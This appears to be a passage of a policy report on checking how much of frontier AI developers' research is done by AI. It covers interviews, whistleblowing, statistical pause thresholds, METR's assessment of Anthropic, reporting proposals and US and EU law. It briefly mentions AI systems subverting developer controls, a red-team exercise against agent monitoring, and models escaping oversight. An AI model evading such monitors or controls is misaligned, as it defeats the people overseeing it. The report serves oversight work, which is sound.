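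Interviews after the fact work badly for the biggest decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, because there are few of them, many people take part, and everyone's memory changes once the result is known. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a few questions to the form that people already complete when they approve such a run. The form would then record whether AI produced the options that people chose from, whether it supplied the analysis or drafted the memo, and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. It would also record how crucial AI was and how people oversaw it.

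### Turning interviews into a correction

Suppose the checker discusses 40 randomly chosen projects of similar size. The developer has graded 16 of them, or 40 percent, at AL4 or above, and the interviews and logs support those grades. But for six of the other 24 projects, the researcher says an agent received a one-line request and returned the finished result, and the log confirms this. Regrading these six at AL4 or above raises the share to 22 of 40, or 55 percent.

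With only 40 projects, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the checker can't say which side of a 50 percent threshold the true share is on. But all six wrong grades were too low, which would happen only once in 64 times if errors in either direction were equally likely. That justifies a larger round of blind grading to measure the error precisely, though it doesn't show that anyone misgraded the work on purpose.

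### Pressure on the people who answer

Employees who own stock in the company may lose money if the AI share crosses a threshold and the company has to delay its next model. Employees may also worry that their answers could affect their jobs, which would make it uncomfortable to tell a checker that an agent did most of last month's work. In Anthropic's interviews, one employee expected that AI would eventually "make me and many others irrelevant".

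Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may protect their reputations by understating AI's part in important decisions. But where a company admires heavy use of AI, staff may exaggerate how much they use it. Chan and colleagues also note that people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. A checker who interviews the same people every year could mistake this change in attitude for a change in the work.

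Staff bound by confidentiality agreements may not know what they are allowed to tell an outsider. The developer should give them written permission to talk to a named checker and promise not to ask afterwards what they said. The checker may be under restrictions too. METR reviewed the February risk report under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details.

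For the most sensitive questions, the checker can use a survey in which a "yes" does not prove anything about the employee who gave it. Each employee privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. The question might be "Since the last report, has anyone asked you to describe an agent's work as your own?" If 120 of 200 employees say "yes", about 100 of those answers come from the coin. The other 20 come from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20 percent of the staff have been asked to do this. The coin flips give this estimate a margin of error of about 14 points, so the method suits large companies and widespread practices.

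### What whistleblowing can add

Interviews mostly uncover what the checker thought to ask about. Whistleblowers can reveal things the checker had no reason to suspect, such as a second set of grades, a team missing from the staff list, or an instruction to turn off logging. They may also know why someone made a change, which is often the only way to tell deliberate misstatement from a careless reorganisation.

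Scher and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers among the ways countries could verify limits on AI research. They think it helps that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. But small numbers also make a source easier to identify. If only four people knew about a change to the grading rules, the company could guess who reported it, even if retaliation is illegal.

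Silence is weak evidence that a figure is honest. Suppose a checker starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a developer has misstated its share. If the figure is false, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody reports it, and if it is true, there is a 2 percent chance of a mistaken or malicious report. All three numbers are invented. When nobody comes forward, the suspicion falls only slightly:

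0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 8%

When somebody does come forward, it rises to

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 53%

A single report therefore deserves an immediate investigation, but in this example such reports are wrong almost half the time. The checker also can't use one report to calculate a corrected share for the whole company. The checker should ask the whistleblower for something to look up, such as a date, a message, a file name, or an earlier version of the grading rules. If the developer's records contain two versions of those rules and the developer disclosed only one, the checker can regrade the same tasks under both and measure how much the change moved the share.

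## Weighing the evidence against a pause threshold

Near a threshold, a checker has to decide whether work should stop or continue based on several uncertain findings. METR faced a version of this problem at Anthropic in autumn 2026, during the fullest outside check of a developer's research so far. METR found that progress was close to the pace that Anthropic's policy treats as a warning, and well-informed people disagreed about whether the company had passed it.

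### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

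METR saw much more data than outsiders normally do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that lists training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. For its September check of a single model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and background information on earlier models.

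Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team held this view, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, reporting that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year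 earlier. The omission matters because, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex real-world work.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
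|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, so a range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects what the benchmarks can show. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. However, Mowshowitz notes that including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9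 and made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also rests on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. One reason to trust the judgement is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its expectations are unlikely to have biased it towards that conclusion.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, though Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on this. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. That would still meet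 the threshold in Anthropic's policy, a doubling "substantially attributable" to AI, because AI need not have doubled the pace by itself.

### What a doubled pace implies about the share

All of these numbers describe a speed-up, not the share of research done by AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers the amount of research labour from the pace of progress.

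Progress comes from more training compute and from using it more efficiently. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, efficiency has to supply all of the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, the rate of progress doubles, producing an 81-fold gain in a year. Compute still triples, so efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one. Cotra estimates that efficiency gains have to accelerate by about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

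Finding efficiency gains takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the acceleration, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10. In informal Slack emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is weak support because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's own figure could be well off in either direction.

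By Amdahl's law, if researchers get 10 times as much done with the same mix of tasks, AI must have taken over or sped up at least 1 − 1/10, or 90 percent, of their original hours. For a factor of 4, the minimum is 75 percent. But AI can speed up work at AL2 or AL3, with a person still in charge. Anthropic's figures of more than 90 percent at AL3 or above and 26 percent at AL4 or above are consistent with a tenfold gain, and they would still be consistent with it if the second figure were 60 percent.

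A doubled pace is therefore good evidence against a developer's claim that AI plays only a small part in its research, but it can't be used to distinguish a share of 26 percent from one of 31. Some of the speed-up may not appear in the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. With a frozen task basket, those additional experiments would hardly change the share. Staff also described AI mostly as helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

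### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy sets the relevant threshold at progress twice as fast as usual, with AI as a plausible cause. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version it gave METR had a different emphasis. Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

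METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

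The gap between the two versions may have an innocent explanation. The central estimate was below 2, so the public sentence was true, and Anthropic had a reason to think the estimate was too high. It gave the less favorable version to an outside evaluator that it knew would publish a review. It also had little to gain directly, since crossing this threshold does not oblige it to stop.

The critical reading starts from the fact that the public version left out Anthropic's belief that it might already have exceeded 2. Readers of "not yet" could not have guessed this. The omission favoured the company, and it is hard to see how the words "close to 2" would have helped a competitor build anything. The policy also covers a doubling that the company expects, and a company near 1.97 on a rising trend had reason to expect one. This is a strong criticism of the wording but much weaker evidence of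 motive, because people who sincerely believed the answer was "not yet" could have written the same sentence. Drafts of the report would help settle the question of motive, especially if someone removed the range from an early one.

Anthropic's position changed over the following months. On 26 October it warned investors in its registration statement that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred "in the past", and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it, because METR had found progress about twice as fast and had attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared the threshold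 met, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment that could go either way. If we treat METR's benchmark interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is only about 40 percent. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI, so if the months before late 2025 were unusually slow, the multiple is smaller by that measure. The redacted evidence may support Cotra, since METR's overall estimate is slightly higher than its benchmark estimate, but Cotra hasn't seen that evidence either.

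Declaring a threshold met because acceleration is expected avoids a long delay, since benchmark trends can reveal faster research only after the resulting models exist. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

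### A procedure for a share near its trigger

The same problem will arise with the share of AI research done by AI. Suppose a law requires a developer to pause when AI leads 30 percent of its research tasks, with each task weighted equally. The developer reports 26 percent. Independent graders re-rate about 330 randomly chosen tasks blind and get 31 percent, with a margin of error of 5 points at 95 percent confidence.

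The checker can proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone measures anything, obtain a decision from whoever set the threshold on how costly a missed pause is compared with a needless one.
2. Calculate from the blind re-rating how likely the true share is to be over the threshold.
3. Adjust that chance for the usage logs, the compute accounts and the interviews.
4. Recommend a pause if the chance is higher than the costs require.
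5. Measure again on a fixed schedule, whatever the result.

For the second step, a margin of 5 points means a standard error of 5/1.96, or 2.55 points. The estimate is 1 point above the threshold, which is 0.39 standard errors. If the error follows a bell curve, the chance that the true share is above the threshold is about 65 percent.

This calculation leaves out the developer's 26 percent because that figure is the claim being tested and shouldn't count as evidence for itself. The developer graded thousands of tasks, so its sampling margin might be only 1.4 points. An average of the two figures that gave more weight to the one with the smaller margin would be 26.4 percent. But that small margin doesn't include any bias in the judge's grades, which the re-rating is meant to detect.

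The re-rating can also be biased. Suppose other reasonable readings of the rule for AL4 could move the graders' result by 8 points either way. The combined margin is then √(5² + 8²), or about 9 points, and the chance that the share is over the threshold falls to 58 percent. METR's benchmark estimate has the same weakness, since its confidence interval covers only one source of error.

### The cost of each mistake

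A needless pause stops a developer whose share is really below the threshold. A missed pause lets one continue whose share is above it. If they cost *N* and *M*, and *p* is the chance of being over, pausing has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

| Cost of a missed pause, compared with a needless one | Chance needed to pause | Decision at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | Continue |
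| The same | 50% | Pause |
| 3 times | 25% | Pause |
| 10 times | 9% | Pause |

With a 65 percent chance that the threshold has been crossed, the developer should continue only if a needless pause would cost nearly twice as much as a missed one. The six-week stop in the earlier example cost the developer $1.5 billion. A pause like that has a 35 percent chance of being needless, so its expected cost is 0.35 × $1.5 billion, or $525 million. Pausing is the better choice if a missed pause would do more than about $800 million of damage ($525 million ÷ 0.65).

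Nobody can estimate that damage well. A needless pause would mostly hurt the developer's shareholders and customers, while a missed one could harm everybody, so the developer should not choose the ratio. Setting the ratio in advance also prevents either side from adjusting it once they know the result.

Evidence about the speed of research, such as METR's finding, should not change the estimate of AI's share of the research, but it should count when deciding whether to pause, because faster research makes a missed pause more harmful. If research is advancing twice as fast, six weeks of continued work produce as much progress as twelve weeks did before, and people have less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

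Grading more tasks can avoid a decision at 65 percent confidence, but it takes much more work when the share is close to the threshold. If 1,000 tasks also give 31 percent, the margin of error shrinks to 2.9 points and the chance that the true share is over the threshold rises to only 75 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 5,800 tasks. If two graders each spent half an hour on every task, that would take 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of one person's working time. If the true share is 40 percent, the first 330 tasks will almost certainly be enough to reach 95 percent.

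### When the other evidence agrees, and when it conflicts

Some evidence is numerical and can change the estimated share directly. Suppose the developer can't explain a tenth of its internal inference. If research agents used all of it, as productively as the known agents, their work rises from 31 units to 31/0.9, or 34.4, against 69 for work that AI did not lead. The share becomes 33.3 percent, and the chance that it is over the threshold rises from 65 to 90 percent. If the developer shows that the unexplained inference was used for evaluations, the chance stays at 65 percent. The checker should therefore ask for this explanation before paying for more grading.

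Other evidence only suggests whether the share is over or under the threshold. The checker can use past checks to estimate how much more often such evidence turns up when a share is over the threshold than when it is under. If the logs suggested a share over the threshold for 40 percent of the teams that proved to be over and 20 percent of those that proved to be under, the ratio is 2. Suppose the ratio is 1.5 for interviews and 1.25 for compute, which is a weak guide to small differences in a share. The checker multiplies the odds that the share is over the threshold, here 65 to 35, by the ratio for each source that suggests it is over, and divides by the ratio for each source that suggests it is under.

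| Evidence | Chance of being over 30% |
|---|---|
| Re-rating alone | 65% |
| Logs, compute and interviews all point over | 87% |
| All three point under | 33% |
| Logs point over, interviews under, compute neither way | 71% |
| Logs point under, interviews over, compute neither way | 58% |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should continue only when all three sources indicate that the share is below the threshold. If a missed pause is three times as bad as an unnecessary one, the developer should pause in every row of the table. The relative weight given to the two mistakes can therefore affect the decision more than everything the checker learns from the other records.

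Multiplying the ratios assumes that the sources make independent errors, which they often don't. If the checker chose the interview projects from the usage logs, both sources will miss the same unlogged work, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Counting two sources that share a starting point as one, with the larger ratio, is safer. If logs and interviews are combined this way, the chance that the share is above the threshold when all three sources put it there is 82 percent rather than 87.

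When the sources conflict, it matters which one gives the higher AI share. Logs leave out most human work, and people tend to remember their own contributions, so it is unsurprising when logs give a higher share than interviews. The checker can review the projects on which the two differ. If an engineer claims to have directed an agent closely, but the log shows one request and an approval four hours later, the log is the better evidence. A researcher's account is better evidence than the log when notes from a week before the agent's session already contain the idea for the experiment.

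The opposite conflict is more worrying. If staff describe agents doing work that isn't in the logs, records are missing, and the true share may be higher than either source suggests. In that case, the 58 percent in the last row is too low. The checker should stop using the logs as evidence for a low share and ask for the missing sessions.

### Central estimate or upper bound

A law could instead contain a mechanical rule, the most natural being to pause when the central estimate reaches 30 percent. A more cautious rule is to pause when the upper end of the 95 percent interval reaches 30 percent, which happens at an estimate of 25 percent if the margin is 5 points. A law that requires proof before a pause would use the lower end, so the developer could continue until the estimate reached 35 percent. The table gives the chance that one measurement triggers a pause under each rule.

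| True share | Upper end reaches 30% | Central estimate reaches 30% | Lower end reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 12% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 25% | 50% | 2.5% | Under 1% |
| 28% | 88% | 22% | Under 1% |
| 32% | Over 99% | 78% | 12% |
| 35% | Over 99% | 97.5% | 50% |

Each rule implies a judgement about how bad a missed pause is compared with a needless one. Using the central estimate treats them as equally bad. Using the upper end means pausing whenever the chance of being over the threshold exceeds 2.5 percent, which makes sense only if a missed pause is at least 39 times as bad as a needless one. Using the lower end reverses that ratio. Someone who considers a missed pause three times as bad as a needless one should pause at an estimate of about 28.3 percent, which falls between the triggers set by the upper end and the central estimate.

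Much of the dispute over Anthropic's speed-up is about whether to judge it by the central estimate or by the range around it. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 is under 2, but its interval extends to 2.8. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" refers to a central estimate, while METR's "plausible" refers to the range. The policy's words "observe or expect" don't specify how sure the company has to be, so both sides could use the same evidence and reach different answers.

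The rules also give developers different incentives. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer with good records can continue for longer, because a margin of 2 points lets it continue until the estimate reaches 28 percent, compared with 25 percent for a margin of 5. Under the lower-bound rule, a developer gains from poor records and from refusing access, since a wider margin keeps the lower end below the threshold. Under the central-estimate rule, the margin doesn't matter. The incentive to keep good records is the best argument for some form of upper bound, even for people who think a ratio of 39 is far too high. An upper bound at 75 percent confidence still rewards good records and corresponds to a ratio of 3.

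However, an upper bound works badly when the margin of error is very wide. METR's benchmark results range as high as 2.9 under different analysis choices, so a rule based on the upper end would have required Anthropic to stop even if the pace had hardly changed. METR's more recent work suggests that this problem will get worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The law should therefore specify who calculates the margin and which sources of error it includes. Otherwise, when a developer has to stop will depend on the outcome of a dispute about statistics.

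### Delay and repeat measurement

The share keeps changing while the checker works. Anthropic's figure rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, or about 4 points a month, although its method may have exaggerated the rise. METR published its assessment 12 weeks after starting it. If a share of 31 percent keeps growing at 4 points a month for 12 weeks, it will be around 42 percent when the result appears. That increase of about 11 points is more than twice the re-rating's margin of error.

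A legislator who wants developers to stop before they pass 30 percent would therefore have to set the trigger near 19 percent or make the check much faster. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, could re-rate a fresh sample every month and report within days. The monthly results would then determine when to pause, and the large investigation would mainly test the method.

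Frequent measurement produces false alarms. Suppose the true share stays at 26 percent all year, and the developer must pause whenever a monthly estimate reaches 30. With a margin of error of 5 points, each estimate has about a 6 percent chance of reaching 30, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 months is 51 percent. Requiring two such estimates in a row reduces that chance to under 4 percent but delays the pause by a month, during which a growing share would rise by 4 points. A compromise is to block new large training runs after one estimate at or above the threshold and require a full stop after a second.

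If the same graders did every monthly reading, any bias they had would also affect all the readings, so the checker should regularly replace some of the graders and have each new group re-rate a few old tasks. The rule for resuming work also needs a margin. If the developer may restart as soon as an estimate falls to 29 percent, chance alone could stop and restart its research several times a year. Requiring two readings of 25 percent or lower before a restart would prevent most of these interruptions.

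## Who should report what, and to whom

Monthly checks like these need someone with a right to see the developer's records, but outsiders now see only what the developer chooses to show them. Anthropic concedes that benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Proposals for disclosing that evidence differ on what developers would report, to whom and how often, and on who would check it.

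### What the developers offer

Anthropic has published measurements of how automated its research tasks are, how it divides its research compute, and how it monitors its agents. It also announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. The company has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

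Such a team is well placed to regrade the tasks behind the 26 percent because it can read the original messages on site. So far, METR's published work at Anthropic has covered risk and the pace of progress. Access alone wouldn't make a regrading convincing. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

OpenAI called for a legal duty to report when it published its usage figures in September 2026, writing that it and other companies should be "required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It promised to keep publishing in the meantime, subject to security and trade-secret limits, and released a second report in November. It said its aims included making public disclosure the norm and developing shared measurement standards.

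The shared standards matter more than the duty to report. OpenAI counts agent-workdays, code, experiments and completed tasks, while Anthropic grades tasks by automation level. If a law only required companies to "track progress", both could carry on as they do now, and nobody could tell which had automated more of its research. The law would also have to assign someone to check the figures. Outside evaluators have already tested other things at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* includes a three-week exercise in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research attacked the company's system for monitoring its agents. The exercise gives some evidence about whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving agent, but none about whether its agents worked 3.1 days for each day worked by a human.

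### What outsiders propose

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend 11 of them to particular actors. Companies would track most of these themselves, starting with the easiest ones to collect, such as researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share. Third parties would estimate headcount and compute from public sources, and would build tools that companies lack, such as time-tracking software and well-designed surveys. Governments would set up confidential reporting for four sensitive metrics: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls, the distribution of compute, and the capital share. The public might see only totals for the whole industry.

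Chan and colleagues list metrics of automation, but none is a single figure for AI's share of the research. They do mention requiring a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, a policy that would need something close to such a figure. A regulator can't enforce that minimum without first deciding how to measure human involvement.

METR came closer to asking for a share in its March 2025 comments to the US government, which recommended that the government "measure the degree of R&D automation and AI reliance" inside the leading American developers. METR has also proposed that developers reveal more about their training and the abilities of their unreleased models. Under this proposal, as summarised in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, the most sensitive information would go only to government bodies, outside researchers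 or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that a duty to disclose risks can give developers a reason to avoid discovering them. Similarly, a developer that has to publish an AI share only if it has calculated one could stop calculating it, so the duty has to cover measurement as well.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) goes further and argues that "verification" is the wrong aim for now. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, finds companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should generate evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Scientists outside the industry would bring different incentives to the debate, since they have less to gain from speed. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder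 for a company to hire a friendly one.

Cotra's complaint applies less to an AI share with a fixed definition than to most safety claims, because someone else can regrade the tasks and show that the share is wrong. But the case for publishing the evidence still applies. If an evaluator announces only that a share of 26 percent is "broadly accurate", readers can't tell whether the evaluator regraded 300 tasks or held two meetings. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which explained its methods in an appendix, left out the code and the prompts METR had given its AI models.

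IFP ties reporting to a definition of "pacing", the word used in the employees' letter of July 2026. Pacing would begin by specifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. A developer that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and talent to serving users and building applications, or to research on safety and on society's resilience. Pacing in this sense doesn't have to slow innovation overall, but it does need two sets of figures. The share of research done by AI could show that a developer had crossed a threshold, but only compute and staffing accounts could show where the resources went afterwards.

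IFP recommends that companies publish information on trends and risks in automated research. It wants Congress to pass laws that protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage those risks. It also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. Without such expertise, a government could be unable to judge whether a reported AI share is credible.

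Of these proposals, only Amodei's November 2026 outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes a power to stop work, by letting the government block risky training. Developers would also have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. They would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would be easier to check than an ordinary threshold, because the new model's share of the research should be zero until the wait ends. A single research session logged under that model's name would show a breach, though the checker would still have to look for copies of the model running under another name.

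| Proposal | What developers report | To whom | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI share, division of compute, monitoring of agents | The public; evaluators see more | Repeatedly, at times it chooses | Evaluators it invites |
| OpenAI | Agent use, code, experiments, completed tasks | The public | September and November 2026 so far | OpenAI, until a law names somebody |
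| Chan and colleagues | Compute, spending, staff time, big decisions, incidents | The public, or the government for sensitive metrics | Tracked over time | Third parties, partly from public sources |
| METR | Training, internal capabilities and the evidence about risk | The public, or selected bodies | With each investigation | Outside scientists |
| IFP | Trends, risk management and incidents | The public | For Congress to decide | A government with a stronger CAISI |
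| Amodei | Risk assessments and test results | The government | Tied to new models | Evaluators inside the companies |

The timing of reports deserves more attention than it gets in most of the proposals. If a share grows as fast as Anthropic's index did, a quarterly figure will be 12 points too low by the time the next one appears.

### What the law already requires

No American or European law on advanced AI yet requires developers to report the share of their AI research done by AI. Three texts cover models that a company uses internally, and a requirement to report the share could be added to any of them.

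California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers the internal use of their models and the risk that a model will evade human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

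The requirement to summarise "any" assessment is weak because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, covering incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a few named routes such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A company that automated half its research would not have to file a report for that reason alone.

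A false share might still violate SB 53 indirectly, because a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its own framework. If the framework set a pause threshold as a share, understating the share would probably break this rule. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The developer in the earlier example gained $1.5 billion by avoiding a six-week stop, so it would not be deterred even if it were certain to be caught.

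New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments enacted in 2026 brought most of it into line with California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. This office would be a natural recipient for reports of the share of AI research done by AI, because a financial regulator is used to auditing numbers that companies would prefer to keep private.

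Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models and normally update it at least every six months while the model is among the most capable they sell. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for risks, but a developer can assess that ability without reporting how much of its own research the model does.

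Models that never go on sale are a harder case in the EU. A recital to the AI Act exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an unreleased research agent, and a regulator could reply that the agent is essential because it builds the next product.

### Protecting the people who report a false figure

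SB 53 gives its special whistleblower protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. But the engineers and analysts who grade tasks are the most likely to know about reclassification, and they may not qualify.

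California law protects employees who report anything they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. While reporting the AI share is voluntary, a false figure may not be a breach. If a statute required developers to report the share, employees who exposed a false figure would be protected without a separate whistleblower law. Overstatement is already better covered because it could mislead investors, and US law protects and sometimes rewards people who report that to the securities regulator.

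In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's act relies on the state's existing labour law. IFP's proposed federal protection would remove these differences, but it should explicitly name false reports about automation. It should also cover contractors, because a developer can move work to them.

### When the evidence would help a rival

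Developers object that the most informative data are also the most useful to their competitors. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment for this reason. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes an analysis of the bottlenecks that might hold back further acceleration.

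The objection has some force. A rival that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had removed, and how, could do the same, so a publication meant to inform people about a dangerous acceleration would add to it. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold these details, and a reader can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company's lead.

The objection is much weaker for an AI share. Knowing that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks doesn't help anyone train a better model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish such figures voluntarily. The secrets are in the task descriptions, agents' transcripts and list of experiments behind the figure, and only a checker needs to see those. A detailed breakdown is a borderline case, because a rival could learn from it which tasks are worth handing to agents. Broad categories such as coding, analysis and decisions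 would give away little.

The simplest way for developers to share their records is to file them confidentially with a government agency. The agency can compare developers and ask questions, and competitors see nothing unless the records leak. Leaks are a real concern. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency holding the research records of five developers would attract far more capable attackers. It would be safer for inspectors to read the records on each developer's premises and keep only their own grades and totals. The public would still have to trust the agency, including to inspect the records properly.

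Industry-wide aggregates would give the public some information, but there are so few leading developers that an average could reveal too much to rivals while telling the public too little. Suppose five developers have shares of 26, 30, 35, 40 and 69 percent. The published average is 40. The developer at 26 can work out that its four rivals average 43.5, while a reader worried about a 50 percent threshold can't tell that one developer is 19 points over it. Publishing the number of developers above the threshold would show that one had crossed it, but not which one. Aggregates are therefore useful for following a trend, but not for deciding when a particular developer should pause.

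A notice that evidence has been withheld at least keeps readers from mistaking the published evidence for all of it. METR could give such a notice at Anthropic, and SB 53 requires one for the documents it covers. A developer that redacts those documents must describe the character of the redaction and justify it as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. Readers still can't tell from the notice whether the hidden evidence supports a higher or lower estimate. An evaluator could therefore publish two estimates, one from the public evidence alone and one from everything it saw.

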